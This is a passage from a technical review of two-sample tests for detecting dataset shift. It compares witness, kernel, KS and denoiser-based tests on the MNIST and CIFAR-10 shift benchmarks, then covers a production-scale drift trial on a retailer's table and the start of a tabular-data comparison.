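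The final 2019 paper makes a weaker claim for univariate tests than the 2018 version. In 2018, Rabanser and colleagues wrote that KS tests on separate dimensions outperformed multivariate tests on the same representations. In 2019 they called the two comparable, which fits the published averages better. They also wrote in 2018 that classifier-based methods perform well when data are plentiful, but changed this in 2019 to say that the domain classifier catches up. The test for BBSDh changed from a likelihood-ratio test to the chi-squared test.

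The 2018 version used the domain classifier to pick out the images that most typify a shift, and left the question of when a shift should cause alarm to future work. In the 2019 version, a person labels the images that the classifier most confidently assigns to the target, and the deployed model's accuracy on them indicates whether the shift is harmful. Rabanser and colleagues report that this takes two to three orders of magnitude fewer labels than there are examples in the sample. They acknowledge that access to any correct labels is a strong assumption, and a reviewer judged the idea preliminary and wanted to see the cases in which it fails. The domain classifier's detection rates alone would not justify using it, but it helps in finding out what has changed, which a KS test on 32 random projections does little to show even when it detects a shift.

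## Learned tests on the same image benchmark

Rabanser and colleagues' domain classifier detected few shifts in small samples, but they tried only one network for it, a ResNet-18. In 2022, Kübler and colleagues reran the ten MNIST and CIFAR-10 shifts with tests that search over many kinds of model. On raw pixels, their test detected shifts about as often as BBSDs with up to 1,000 target images and more often with 10,000, where its detection rate was 0.87 against 0.79. The lead at 10,000 comes entirely from small and medium Gaussian noise, which barely changes a classifier's softmax outputs.

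### How a witness test works

MMD takes its witness function from a fixed family, whereas a witness test learns a real-valued score h from part of the data:

1. Split the source sample and the target sample into halves, one for training and one for testing.
2. Label the source training examples 1 and the target training examples 0, and fit h to these labels by minimising the squared error.
3. Score the held-out examples. The statistic τ is the mean score of the held-out source examples minus the mean score of the held-out target examples.
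4. Run a permutation test on the held-out scores. If T of B shuffles give a difference of at least τ, the p-value is (T + 1)/(B + 1).

The function h stays fixed during the shuffling, so step 4 needs no retraining. The held-out examples are also not used to fit h. If no shift has occurred, every shuffle is equally likely, and the false-positive rate stays at or below α even if h is poor. Kübler and colleagues checked this on two low-dimensional datasets with 500 runs per sample size and found rates of 4.8% and 4.3%.

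With equal samples, N held-out examples in total and α = 0.05, the chance of rejection is approximately

power = Φ(√N × SNR − 1.645), with SNR = τ/σ and σ² = 2(Var_source h + Var_target h)

where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function and τ is the true difference in mean score. The best witness is therefore the one with the largest signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). Standard software does not maximise this ratio, and estimates of it from small batches of data are biased. But Kübler and colleagues prove that, once h has its best scale and offset, its squared error equals

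0.25/(1 + SNR²)

so minimising the error also maximises the power. A constant score has an error of 0.25. A witness that lowers this by only 1% has an SNR of about 0.1, which gives a 94% chance of rejection with 1,000 held-out examples. A model that looks almost useless as a classifier can thus make a good detector.

The ideal witness is h(x) = p(x)/(p(x) + q(x)), the probability that an example came from the source when both samples are equally large. A classifier trained with cross-entropy loss estimates this probability, so its output can serve as the witness.

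### Why thresholding loses power

The domain classifier test is a witness test in which h takes only the values 0 and 1. With equal samples, its accuracy is the average of two shares, the share of source examples labelled 1 and the share of target examples labelled 0:

accuracy = ½ × (mean h over source) + ½ × (1 − mean h over target) = ½ + τ/2

Testing whether accuracy exceeds one half is therefore the same as testing whether τ exceeds zero. The drawback of the binary version is that an example with a score of 0.51 counts as much as one with 0.99.

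If the scores follow two normal distributions with equal spread and slightly different means, cutting them at the midpoint multiplies the SNR by √(2/π), about 0.80, so the binary test needs about 57% more held-out examples for the same power. Kübler and colleagues measured the loss of power on Blob, a mixture of nine Gaussian clusters whose shapes differ between the two samples. With one minute of training, the test on class probabilities detected the difference in 54% of 500 trials at a sample size of 180 and in 95% at 360. Scaling the SNRs implied by those rates by 0.80 predicts rates of 40% and 84% for the binary test, and the measured rates were 39% and 84%. Some of this agreement may be luck, because the scores on Blob need not be normal.

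Thresholding can also fail completely when the shift is small. If the target has lost a tenth of its zeros, the ideal score is about 0.524 for a zero and 0.4975 for any other digit. If every score were 0.003 too high, all ten digits would score above one half. The binary test would then assign every image to the source and detect no shift, but the difference in mean scores would be unchanged.

### Average detection rates

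Kübler and colleagues fit h with AutoGluon, an automated machine-learning (AutoML) package that trains, tunes and combines many models within a time limit, here five minutes. They used its tool for tabular data, which treats each pixel as a column and has no special handling for images. One version used a pretrained classifier's softmax outputs instead of the pixels. They added two kernel tests. MMDAgg runs MMD with several kernels on the full samples and adjusts the thresholds for multiple testing. MMD-D trains a neural network to define the kernel, which requires splitting the data.

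| Test | n = 10 | n = 50 | n = 100 | n = 500 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoML, raw pixels, squared loss | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| AutoML, raw pixels, class probability | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| AutoML, raw pixels, binary | 0.03 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| AutoML, softmax outputs | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
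| MMDAgg | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| MMD-D | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| BBSDs + KS (2019) | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Domain classifier (2019) | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.67 |

As in the 2019 study, each rate is an average over 300 runs, with a standard error of up to 0.03. Kübler and colleagues count 33 experiments per dataset rather than 30, but averaging over the ten shifts reproduces their overall rates.

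The comparison favours BBSDs. The AutoML tests always received as many source images as target images and used half of each for training, so at n = 100 they compared 50 source scores with 50 target scores. BBSDs needs no such split, and the knock-out rates suggest that it compared its 100 target images with about 10,000 source images. A near tie at n = 100 is therefore a better result for AutoML than it looks. BBSDs also benefits from a classifier already trained on at least 40,000 labelled images, though in deployment that classifier exists anyway.

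At n = 10,000, both methods have the same number of source images. AutoML scores 0.08 higher than BBSDs when it uses raw pixels (about two and a half standard errors) and 0.07 lower when it uses softmax outputs (about two standard errors). The learned test did not outperform ten KS tests on the same kind of representation, probably because learning the statistic leaves only half the data for testing.

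#### The 2019 domain classifier

The binary AutoML test and the 2019 domain classifier both reduce each image to a guess about whether it came from the source or the target. The AutoML test detects 43% of shifts at n = 100 and 86% at n = 10,000, compared with 21% and 67% for the domain classifier. Much of the domain classifier's weaker performance therefore came from its fixed architecture and training rather than from testing a classifier's accuracy. When there are few images, AutoGluon can use simpler models than a ResNet-18.

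At n = 10 neither does well, since only ten images remain for testing. Keeping the class probability raises the AutoML rate from 0.03 to 0.19. The gain is 0.08 at n = 1,000 and 0.01 at n = 10,000, where most of the shifts are easy to detect either way.

#### The choice of software

Replacing AutoGluon with Auto-Sklearn lowered the detection rate on raw pixels to 0.38 at n = 100 and 0.49 at n = 10,000. At n = 10,000, the difference between the two packages is 0.38, which is larger than any difference between representations in the 2019 KS results at that size. The score for AutoML on raw pixels therefore does not transfer from one package to another.

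Training time mattered less. At n = 10,000, AutoGluon reached 0.81 after one minute of training and 0.88 after ten, while at n = 100 it reached 0.46 after either. On Higgs, a low-dimensional physics dataset with a faint difference between the samples, training for ten minutes instead of one slightly lowered the rate at 1,000 examples, from 0.13 to 0.09, but raised it at 10,000, from 0.94 to 0.99. Kübler and colleagues suspect that AutoGluon overfits its own validation data when there are few examples.

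A learned test can also be a poor choice when the likely change is known. In a toy example with two normal distributions of equal mean and unequal spread, the classical F-test for equal variances detected the difference in 88% of trials with 50 examples, and AutoML in 15%. (The paper gives the variances as 1.0 and 1.5, but the F-test's rates fit standard deviations of 1.0 and 1.5.)

#### The kernel tests

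MMDAgg had higher detection rates than AutoML on raw pixels at n = 10 and n = 50, though by no more than one standard error. From n = 500 onwards, AutoML's rates were clearly higher. MMDAgg doesn't need to set aside half the images for training, which helps most when images are scarce. Its developers later ran the benchmark with other settings, so these may not be its best rates.

MMD-D performed worse than AutoML on raw pixels at every sample size above 10, and at n = 10,000 it was the weakest of the six new tests. Kübler and colleagues used the network architectures that MMD-D's developers had chosen for MNIST and CIFAR-10, so these results, like those of the domain classifier, reflect fixed architectures. In theory, a perfectly trained deep kernel has no advantage over a perfectly trained witness in large samples, because the kernel with the highest asymptotic power is the product h(x)h(x′)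 of two ideal witness scores.

### Raw pixels against softmax outputs

#### A probable error in the published labels

Kübler and colleagues also report detection rates for each shift, but five of the row labels are probably wrong. With the labels as printed, AutoML on raw pixels at n = 1,000 detects small image shifts more often than medium ones (53% against 30%) and knock-outs more often than either (83%).

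The paper's appendix contradicts these row labels. It groups the shifts into small, medium and large and gives average rates on raw pixels of 0.47, 0.61 and 0.88 at n = 1,000. Under the 2019 grouping, the printed labels would give 0.67, 0.53 and 0.78. The averages match the appendix if the rows labelled small image, medium image, large image, adversarial and knock-out instead hold the results for adversarial, knock-out, small image, medium image and large image, respectively.

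The knock-out label is also inconsistent with theory. Under that label, the softmax version detects 77% of knock-outs at n = 100. But with 50 held-out images on each side, the power formula gives even an ideal witness about a 76% chance of detecting that a whole class is missing, 23% for half the class and 7% for a tenth, an average of 35%.

The following table uses the corrected order, which is an inference and not a published correction:

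| Shift | Label as printed | Pixels, n = 100 | Softmax, n = 100 | Pixels, n = 1,000 | Softmax, n = 1,000 | Pixels, n = 10,000 | Softmax, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small noise | same | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.63 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| Medium noise | same | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.83 | 0.13 |
| Large noise | same | 0.67 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Adversarial | small image | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
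| Knock-out | medium image | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Small image shift | large image | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Medium image shift | adversarial | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Large image shift | knock-out | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Medium image shift + knock-out | same | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Only class 0 + medium image shift | same | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

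The adversarial and medium image rows could still be in the wrong order. Both belong to the medium group, and they fit the 2019 rates about equally well either way. The knock-out row is more certain, because its softmax rates of 0.10, 0.47 and 0.60 are close to BBSDs' rates of 0.07, 0.40 and 0.70.

The correction weakens one claim by Kübler and colleagues, who give knock-outs as their example of a shift that softmax outputs make easier to detect, especially in small samples. In the corrected row, the softmax version detects 3 of 30 knock-outs at n = 100 and the pixel version detects none, which is weak evidence of a difference.

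#### Where each representation wins

Softmax outputs do better than raw pixels on most shifts at n = 100 and n = 1,000. The classifier already recognises digits and objects, so the witness learns from only ten informative numbers per image. On raw pixels, it must find the relevant pattern among hundreds or thousands of columns, using half of a small sample. Kübler and colleagues describe this as the usual bias-variance trade-off. A pretrained representation needs fewer examples than raw pixels, but it can discard the information needed to detect a shift, which raw pixels always keep.

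Small noise is the main case of a hidden shift. Across all eight sample sizes, the softmax version rejected in 10 of 240 runs with small noise, or 4%, about the rate expected from a test with α = 0.05 when there is no shift. The pixel version detected the same noise in 80% of runs at n = 10,000.

These two noise shifts decide the overall ranking. The average over the other eight, which does not depend on how the rows are labelled, is:

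| Test | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoML, raw pixels | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| AutoML, softmax outputs | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| BBSDs + KS (2019) | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.94 |

Without weak noise, BBSDs is ahead at all three sizes. A learned test on pixels is therefore mainly useful for monitoring the sensor, not for predicting the classifier's errors.

When a shift altered every image, or removed or replaced a whole class, AutoML on raw pixels detected it in all runs at n = 10,000, against 86% for BBSDs. At a shifted fraction of 10%, the rates were nearly equal, at 68% and 66%. More data therefore does not enable BBSDs to detect every kind of shift, whereas the pixel test's remaining misses are mostly shifts with a small shifted fraction.

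#### Whether MNIST makes noise too easy

Part of the pixel test's success with weak noise may be specific to MNIST, whose black borders make any noise easy to see. A model could learn to spot this noise from a few examples.

The detection rates fit this explanation. AutoML on raw pixels detects small and medium noise almost equally often at nearly every sample size, even though medium noise is ten times as strong. Both can be detected from background pixels that should be exactly zero. If the test had to distinguish noise from the ordinary variation between images, medium noise should be easier to detect.

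The rise in detection rate with sample size fits too. Half of the 30 runs use MNIST. Suppose the test detected nothing on CIFAR-10, but on MNIST it detected small noise at n = 50 whenever at least half of the images were noisy, and by n = 500 it also detected noise in only 10% of them. The combined rates would be 0.33 at n = 50 and 0.50 at n = 500, which match the published values. Kübler and colleagues report only averages over the two datasets, so this split is a conjecture.

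At least nine of the 15 CIFAR-10 runs must have detected the shift at n = 10,000, because at most 15 of the 24 detections came from MNIST. Weak noise in photographs is therefore detectable from pixels, but probably only with thousands of images. The rate of 0.40 at n = 100 is unlikely on photographs.

### Path-based inference

Later work replaces the source-or-target classifier with the networks behind image generators. English, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Sample Testing via Path-based Inference*, add Gaussian noise to the source and target examples in matched amounts and compare the denoisers that best recover the originals. At noise level s, an example x becomes

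a·x + b·z, with a = sin²(πs) and b² = ½ − 2s²

where z is standard Gaussian noise and s runs from 0 to ½. At s = ½ the example is unchanged, and at s = 0 only noise is left, identical for source and target. The path from the source data to pure noise and on to the target data is symmetric about its midpoint if the two distributions are the same.

English and colleagues prove that two distributions are equal if and only if their ideal denoisers agree at any single noise level between the two extremes. This holds because adding a known amount of Gaussian noise never makes two different distributions identical, and the ideal denoiser determines the distribution of the noisy examples. In practice, they train neural networks as denoisers, measure prediction errors on held-out examples and combine the results over many noise levels. They compute the p-value by permutation. The statistic is again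 a difference between average scores, so a user can look up which examples contributed most to a rejection.

The false-positive guarantee holds in finite samples for any trained networks, as it does for the AutoML test. The power guarantee is weaker, because the detection rate is sure to approach 1 as n grows only if the networks learn the denoisers accurately. No theorem can guarantee that for a particular sample size. Power can stay low until the sample is large. On Higgs, AutoML's detection rate was 0.09 at 1,000 examples and 0.98 at 10,000, with the same five-minute training limit.

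English and colleagues report gains in power of up to 33 percentage points over the strongest competing test on one synthetic benchmark and on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and OrganAMNIST (images of organs from CT scans). All tests had the same total number of examples, so this comparison is fairer than the one between AutoML and the 2019 BBSDs rates. The best version of the method varied with the type of data. The benchmarks don't include CIFAR-10, so the result can't be placed in the ranking above.

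## Reproductions of the image benchmark and a production-scale trial

Kübler and colleagues compared their tests with the published BBSDs scores without rerunning BBSDs. Two other groups reran it, and each found a representation that detected more shifts. In 2026, a third group reproduced part of the 2019 benchmark without BBSDs, then tried five tests on a table of 137.5 million rows from an online retailer.

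### Concepts as a representation

In *Failing Conceptually* (2021), Wijaya, Kazhdan and colleagues applied the 2019 shifts to two collections of computer-generated images. Each dSprites image shows a white square, ellipse or heart on a black background. Each 3dshapes image shows a coloured object against a coloured wall and floor. Every image is generated from known properties, such as size, position and colour, which Wijaya and colleagues call concepts. An experimenter can therefore make one size rarer without changing anything else.

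For BBSDs and BBSDh, they trained a classifier to predict shape on dSprites (three classes) and the combination of size and shape on 3dshapes (32 classes). The classifier was 100% accurate on both datasets. For the new representation, they trained a second network to predict every concept and ran the tests on its outputs, again as either softmax probabilities or hard labels. They used PCA and random projection as baselines. Sample sizes ranged from 10 to 10,000, as in 2019, but they ran each setting 100 times instead of five.

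They also added a shift that removes or adds images with a particular concept value, such as one size. They call this a concept shift, but that term usually means a change in p(y|x). Changing how common small hearts are doesn't change which images are labelled as hearts, so by the standard definitions this is a covariate shift.

BBSDs no longer outperformed every other representation. When a shift affected the label that the classifier predicts, as a knock-out does, BBSDs and the concept representation performed about equally well, and PCA and random projection failed. When the mix of sizes or positions changed on dSprites, the concept representation detected the shift, BBSDh never did, and BBSDs did only in some cases with large samples. For positions, even PCA or random projection did better than BBSDs. Wijaya and colleagues published the detection rates only as graphs, so the ranking is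 clear only where the gaps are wide.

A network that recognises shapes perfectly has learned to ignore size and position, so its outputs barely change when size or position changes. A change in the mix of sizes is an ordinary event, though Rabanser and colleagues had thought shifts hidden from the outputs very unlikely unless someone engineers them. The change is harmless to this classifier, which is right at every size.

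The concept representation had an unusual advantage because its network was trained on labels for the same properties that the experimenters then altered. Few real datasets have such labels, and a change in an unlabelled property could still go unnoticed.

The concepts also help to explain a detected shift. Wijaya and colleagues rank them by each concept's test statistic divided by the sum over all concepts. The ranking identified the altered concept in their examples, but with hard labels it probably favours concepts with many values. Without any shift, a chi-squared statistic averages one less than the number of categories, which is 39 for the 40 rotations in dSprites and 5 for the six sizes. Rotation would then score about eight times as high as size.

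On 3dshapes, hard labels did much better than softmax outputs for some shifts, the reverse of the 2019 result. Wijaya and colleagues attribute this to subtle differences between the 32 classes, which produce borderline softmax values. For knock-outs, the difference between the statistical tests could also explain the result. Removing one of 32 equally common classes creates a gap of only 0.031 in any single softmax output. With 10,000 source images, the KS threshold for 32 outputs falls to that level at about n = 5,800. The chi-squared test used on hard labels combines the evidence from all classes. With a perfect classifier, it would detect the missing class in about nine of ten runs at n = 1,000.

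### Hidden layers against softmax outputs

A classifier's earlier layers may keep information that its softmax outputs lose. *MAGDiff* (Arnal, Hensel and colleagues, 2023) tested this on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and three other image datasets. The method takes one layer of the trained classifier and records, for each connection, the incoming activation times the connection's weight. It then measures how far the resulting matrix is from the average matrix for each class in the training data, which gives ten distances per image when there are ten classes. The test is the same as for BBSDs, KS with Bonferroni on ten dimensions, so only the representation differs.

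The hidden-layer distances detected 41% of shifts at n = 100 and 80% at n = 1,000, averaged over Gaussian noise, blur and image transformations, compared with 25% and 59% for BBSDs. The gaps were widest on blur. With half of the MNIST images strongly blurred and n = 100, the hidden-layer distances detected 92% of shifts and BBSDs detected 5%. Arnal and colleagues found no gain on label shift, which they had expected because the softmax outputs already summarise the network's information about the label.

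The size of the gain depends on the dataset and the layer. On Fashion-MNIST, the last layer scored slightly below BBSDs (45% against 46%), while the third layer from the end scored 54%. Some of the gain may also come from the threshold. With the weakest noise on MNIST, BBSDs rejected in almost none of 1,500 runs, far below the 5% allowed at α = 0.05, so a fairer threshold would probably have narrowed the gap.

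### The 2026 reproduction

Pullu and colleagues, most of whom work for the Turkish online retailer Trendyol, re-implemented three of the fourteen combinations from 2019: KS on raw pixels, KS on random projections, and MMD on raw pixels. They left out BBSDs, so their results cannot confirm or refute its lead.

For each combination, they averaged the absolute difference between their detection rates and the published ones across the sample sizes. The averages range from 0.030 to 0.053. This is close agreement, because two independent sets of 300 runs would differ by about 0.03 on average by chance when the true rate is near one half. However, it is not close enough to determine the order of the middle-ranked methods, which often differ by only 0.01 or 0.02.

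Random projections are the exception. Their reproduced rates are about 0.01 at n = 10 and 0.41 at n = 1,000, compared with the 0.15 and 0.55 that Rabanser and colleagues published. The differences are 0.140 and 0.137, both more than three standard errors. In the published results at n = 1,000, BBSDs led the six KS combinations and the other five were about level. The lower reproduced rate would put random projections clearly last.

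Pullu and colleagues attribute the gap at n = 10 to the KS statistic's few possible values in small samples. That explanation works if the source sample is also small. With ten images on each side, the statistic moves in steps of 0.1, and a test on 32 dimensions can reject only when the statistic is 0.9 or above. With the 10,000 source images that the 2019 study seems to have used, the steps are much smaller. The two studies may therefore have used different source samples. Pullu and colleagues do not fully explain the gap at n = 1,000. A different random draw of the projection weights could account for part of it.

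#### MNIST and CIFAR-10 separately

A reviewer of the 2019 study had objected to averaging over the two datasets. The reproduction separates them, and the difference at n = 1,000 is large:

| Shift | Test | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image shift combined with a class change | all three | 100% | about 60% |
| Knock-out | MMD, raw pixels | 60% | 27% |
| Knock-out | KS, raw pixels or projections | at most 27% | at most 13% |
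| Adversarial | MMD, raw pixels | – | 7% |
| Adversarial | KS, raw pixels or projections | – | 0% |

The knock-out and adversarial rates come from 15 runs each, so 7% is a single detection. Even so, the adversarial results show a difference between BBSDs and raw pixels. In the 2019 study, BBSDs detected 25 of 30 adversarial shifts at n = 1,000. At most 15 of those detections were on MNIST, so BBSDs detected the shift in at least 10 of the 15 CIFAR-10 runs. In the 15 raw-pixel runs, KS detected no adversarial shifts and MMD detected one, probably because the attack's small changes to each pixel are lost in the ordinary variation between photographs. This comparison assumes that the adversarial images in the two studies were about equally strong.

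Raw pixels did better on knock-outs than the 2019 averages suggest. With raw pixels, MMD detected 13 of 30 over both datasets, compared with 12 of 30 for BBSDs in 2019. Pullu and colleagues describe these detections as an indirect effect of the change in class proportions, but a knock-out changes the input distribution itself.

#### Noise

For Gaussian noise, Pullu and colleagues report the median p-value over 30 runs that cover both datasets and all three intensities. When every image is noisy, the median for KS on raw pixels is below 0.05 from n = 50. MMD needs n = 1,000 to reach that threshold, and at that sample size the median for KS on random projections is still 0.071. When only 10% of images are noisy, KS on raw pixels needs n = 10,000.

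These results fit the idea that the black borders of MNIST images make noise easy to detect from raw pixels. A random projection adds each border pixel to pixels that vary from digit to digit, which hides the noise. But the median pools the two datasets, so it does not show how much of the effect comes from MNIST.

### Streams in which only the labelling rule changes

Pullu and colleagues next tested 20 artificial data streams in which p(y|x) changes but p(x) does not. A test on the inputs alone should not reject here, so they tested the features and label jointly. The null hypothesis becomes p(x, y) = q(x, y), and the method requires labels or a substitute such as the model's predictions.

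Each test compared the first half of each stream with the second. KS on random projections, the sliced Wasserstein distance, exact MMD and a faster version of MMD detected the change in all five families of streams. KS on separate columns detected it in three families and missed it in every stream of the other two.

Such a miss can occur when a labeling rule reverses. Suppose x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the label y is 1 when x is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. After the reversal, y is 1 when x is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Each column has the same distribution as before, but x + y, which used to fall outside the range 0.5 to 1.5, now falls inside it. A random projection forms sums of this kind, so a KS test on the projection can detect the change.

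The perfect scores are less impressive for the sliced Wasserstein distance. This statistic projects both samples onto random lines, measures on each line how far one sample's values would have to move to match the other's, and averages the results. Pullu and colleagues report a shift whenever the distance exceeds 0.05, whatever the sample size. In 60 image comparisons without a shift, this rule raised false alarms 50% to 100% of the time, depending on the sample size, so its alarms on every stream provide little evidence that it can detect a shift.

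They also slid two adjacent windows of 5,000 examples each along the streams to locate the changes. MMD found every change in three of the four families they plotted. KS on random projections had only partial success, in two families, despite its perfect score on whole halves.

### The trial on 137.5 million rows

The production table feeds Trendyol's live recommendation system, which ranks collections of products. Of its 164 columns, 158 hold single numbers, and 148 of those contained only zeros. The ten usable columns were three identifiers, the size of the collection, and six measures of how well a collection matches a given product.

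The table has no real outcome column, so Pullu and colleagues made one. Under rule A, a row's label is 1 if the image similarity is above zero, which holds for 22% of rows. Under rule B, it is 1 if the text similarity is above zero, which holds for 45%. The two rules disagree on 57% of rows. To inject drift, they switched some labels from rule A to rule B and left the features alone:

share of labels changed = progress × severity × scope × 0.572

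Progress runs from 0 before the drift to 1 at its height. Scope is the share of rows exposed to the drift, and severity is the chance that an exposed row switches if the rules disagree on it. At full drift, about 26% of labels change in the strong regime (severity 0.75, scope 0.60) and about 1.4% in the weak regime (severity 0.25, scope 0.10). Each regime has four scenarios, in which the drift arrives suddenly, along an S-shaped curve, linearly, or in alternating blocks.

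They ordered the rows, cut them into 50 buckets of about 2.75 million, and started the drift about 60% of the way through. Each test compared every bucket with a fixed source sample, using the ten features and the label together. These are the averages over all eight scenarios:

| Test | Target rows | Source rows | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Correlation with injected drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
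| KS per column | 20,000 | 10,000 | 100% | 100% | −0.09 |
| KS on random projections | 20,000 | 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 0.11 |
| Exact MMD | 3,000 | 3,000 | 100% | 98% | −0.02 |
| Random-feature MMD | 2.75 million | 100,000 | 40% | 3% | 0.43 |
| Sliced Wasserstein | 2.75 million | 100,000 | 48% | 10% | 0.42 |

#### Why KS rejected everywhere

The KS test on separate columns rejected in every bucket, with or without injected drift. Pullu and colleagues trace this to two identifier columns, one with about 5.9 million distinct values and the other with about 183,000. A KS test treats identifiers as quantities, although their size means nothing. The test used the first 10,000 rows of the source table and the first 20,000 rows of each bucket, and these contained different ranges of identifiers. The resulting gap was about 0.20 in every bucket, while the KS threshold for samples of this size and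 11 columns is about 0.021.

Under the Bonferroni rule, one mismatched column is enough to signal drift. The injected drift produced a gap of only about 0.06 in the label column, which the larger gap concealed. But 0.06 is nearly three times the threshold, so the test might well have detected strong drift without the identifiers. Pullu and colleagues have not tried removing them or drawing both samples the same way, so it is unclear how much of the failure comes from the identifiers and how much from the sampling.

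All three tests that rejected almost everywhere used only the first rows of each bucket, while the two that worked used whole buckets. The trial therefore does not show that MMD with random features is a better statistic than exact MMD or KS. Pullu and colleagues suspect that exact MMD's rejections came from small differences in kernel width between buckets, but the unrepresentative rows could also have caused them.

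#### MMD with random features

Exact MMD compares every pair of examples, which is impossible with millions of rows. Random Fourier features avoid this because the Gaussian kernel k(a, b) equals the average of cos(ω·(a − b)) over random vectors ω, called frequencies. One draws R frequencies and records cos(ω·x) and sin(ω·x) for every example. The statistic then needs only the mean of each:

MMD² ≈ (1/R) × sum over frequencies of [(difference in mean cosine)² + (difference in mean sine)²]

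The running time grows in proportion to the number of rows. Each bucket took about 2.7 seconds, compared with 36 seconds for exact MMD on 3,000 rows.

*Computational-Statistical Trade-off in Kernel Two-Sample Testing with Random Fourier Features* (Choi and Kim, 2024) proves that if the number of random features, R, is fixed, there are infinitely many pairs of different distributions that the approximate test detects at a rate barely above α, however large the samples. If R grows with the sample size, even very slowly, the detection rate approaches 1 for any fixed difference. Pullu and colleagues fixed R at 200 in the trial and 500 on the images. On the images, the false-positive rate was consistent with 5% at every sample size, though 60 comparisons are too few to distinguish 5% from 10%.

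In the strong regime, random-feature MMD detected 80.4% of drifted buckets, with a false-positive rate of 3.2% and a correlation of 0.94 with the amount of injected drift. It caught 20 of 21 buckets with sudden drift and 15 of 21 with gradual drift. The sliced Wasserstein distance detected 82.7%, but its false-positive rate was about 10%. Each scenario had only one injection run, and all runs used the same table and source sample. Even if the buckets are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the gradual-drift detection rate is 50% to 86%.

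The false-positive rates reported for random-feature MMD are weak evidence of how often the test would raise a false alarm on another table. Pullu and colleagues set its threshold at the 99th percentile of the 29 pre-drift buckets in one strong scenario, rounded up to 0.003. With 29 values, that percentile falls between the two largest, so one bucket will normally exceed it. The reported rates are 1 in 29 for three of the strong scenarios and 1 in 38 for the fourth, and the alarm is almost certainly bucket 25 each time. That bucket's statistic is about 20 times the pre-drift average in every scenario. Its collections are 19% larger than usual and its similarity scores are 11% to 13% lower, so the test was right to flag it. The trial therefore has no clear example of a false alarm from this test.

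#### The weak regime

Random-feature MMD detected none of the weak drift. Pullu and colleagues call this a failure point for their settings, not a fundamental limit, and the arithmetic supports this. At full drift, the strong regime changes 18 times as many labels as the weak one. MMD² grows with the square of the change, so the strong regime's signal is 324 times as large. Weak drift could reach the threshold of 0.003 only if strong drift produced a value near 1, but the reported averages imply that strong drift produced a few thousandths. Larger buckets therefore could not have helped at that threshold.

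The correlation of about −0.09 in the weak regime is also poor evidence that the statistic failed to follow the drift. A single spike at bucket 25, with no variation elsewhere, would give correlations of about −0.12 under sudden drift and −0.08 under recurring drift, close to the reported −0.09 and −0.08.

A much simpler test, comparing the share of positive labels, might have detected the weak drift. At its height, the injection raises that share by about 0.57 percentage points. With 100,000 source rows and 2.75 million target rows, the standard error is 0.13 points if the rows are independent, so the change is about four standard errors. Natural differences between buckets could still hide it, since a 2% relative difference in the share would be 0.44 points.

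## Twenty-one tabular datasets

BBSDs led the 2019 ranking on images, but the 2026 trial on a retailer's production table did not include it. In 2021 Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt of the software company Dataiku tested it on 21 smaller tables. KS tests on the raw features came first overall, and BBSDs came first only when the class proportions changed.

### Design

The datasets come from the public collections OpenML and Kaggle and cover topics such as income, credit card fraud and electricity prices. They have 5 to 370 features, and the rarest class makes up 0.17% to 47% of the rows. The deployed model, trained on 1,000 rows, is a random forest, a classifier that averages many decision trees. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt drew 2,000 source rows and 2,000 target rows from the remaining data, altered the target rows, and compared n = 10, 100, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 rows from each set. They repeated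 this over five random splits.

The equal sample sizes make shifts harder to detect than in the 2019 study, which seems to have used 10,000 source images in every test. With two softmax outputs and 1,000 target rows, a KS test detects a shift when the largest gap between the source and target cumulative distributions is about 0.066 with 1,000 source rows, or 0.049 with 10,000.

The ten shift types come in 19 settings. A knock-out removes 25% or 40% of the largest class, and "only-one" keeps only one minority class. Small or medium Gaussian noise affects some numeric features in half or all of the rows. Two adversarial attacks each change 25% or 50% of the rows. The other four types imitate selection bias, a kind of shift the image study did not include.

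### The selection-bias shifts

A selection rule can change the class proportions even if it depends only on the features. If a bank stops receiving applications from people on low incomes, a smaller share of its applicants will probably default, although nobody's chance of default has changed.

Joint subsampling keeps few of the rows far from the mean. Subsampling treats each feature separately and mostly drops rows with low values. Under-sampling keeps half of the rows, selecting those close to the minority class. Over-sampling replaces half of the rows with artificial ones interpolated between existing rows.

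Over-sampling is the least realistic of the four shifts. It interpolates between rows, so a row with two children and a row with three can produce a household with 2.5 children, a value that no source row contains. The random forests need categories as columns of zeros and ones, and interpolation could put fractions in those columns too. These impossible values may be part of the reason three of the six detectors found this shift in every run at n = 1,000.

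### Ranks and detection rates

Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt gave each detector a score for the smallest sample at which it found a shift, from 5 for n = 10 down to 1 for n = 2,000, and 0 if it never did. They then ranked the six detectors on every dataset. The table gives the detection rates at n = 1,000 and, in the last row, the average rank over all shifts, where 1 is best:

| Shift | BBSDs | BBSDh | KS, raw features | KS, PCA | KS, random projection | Domain classifier |
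|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
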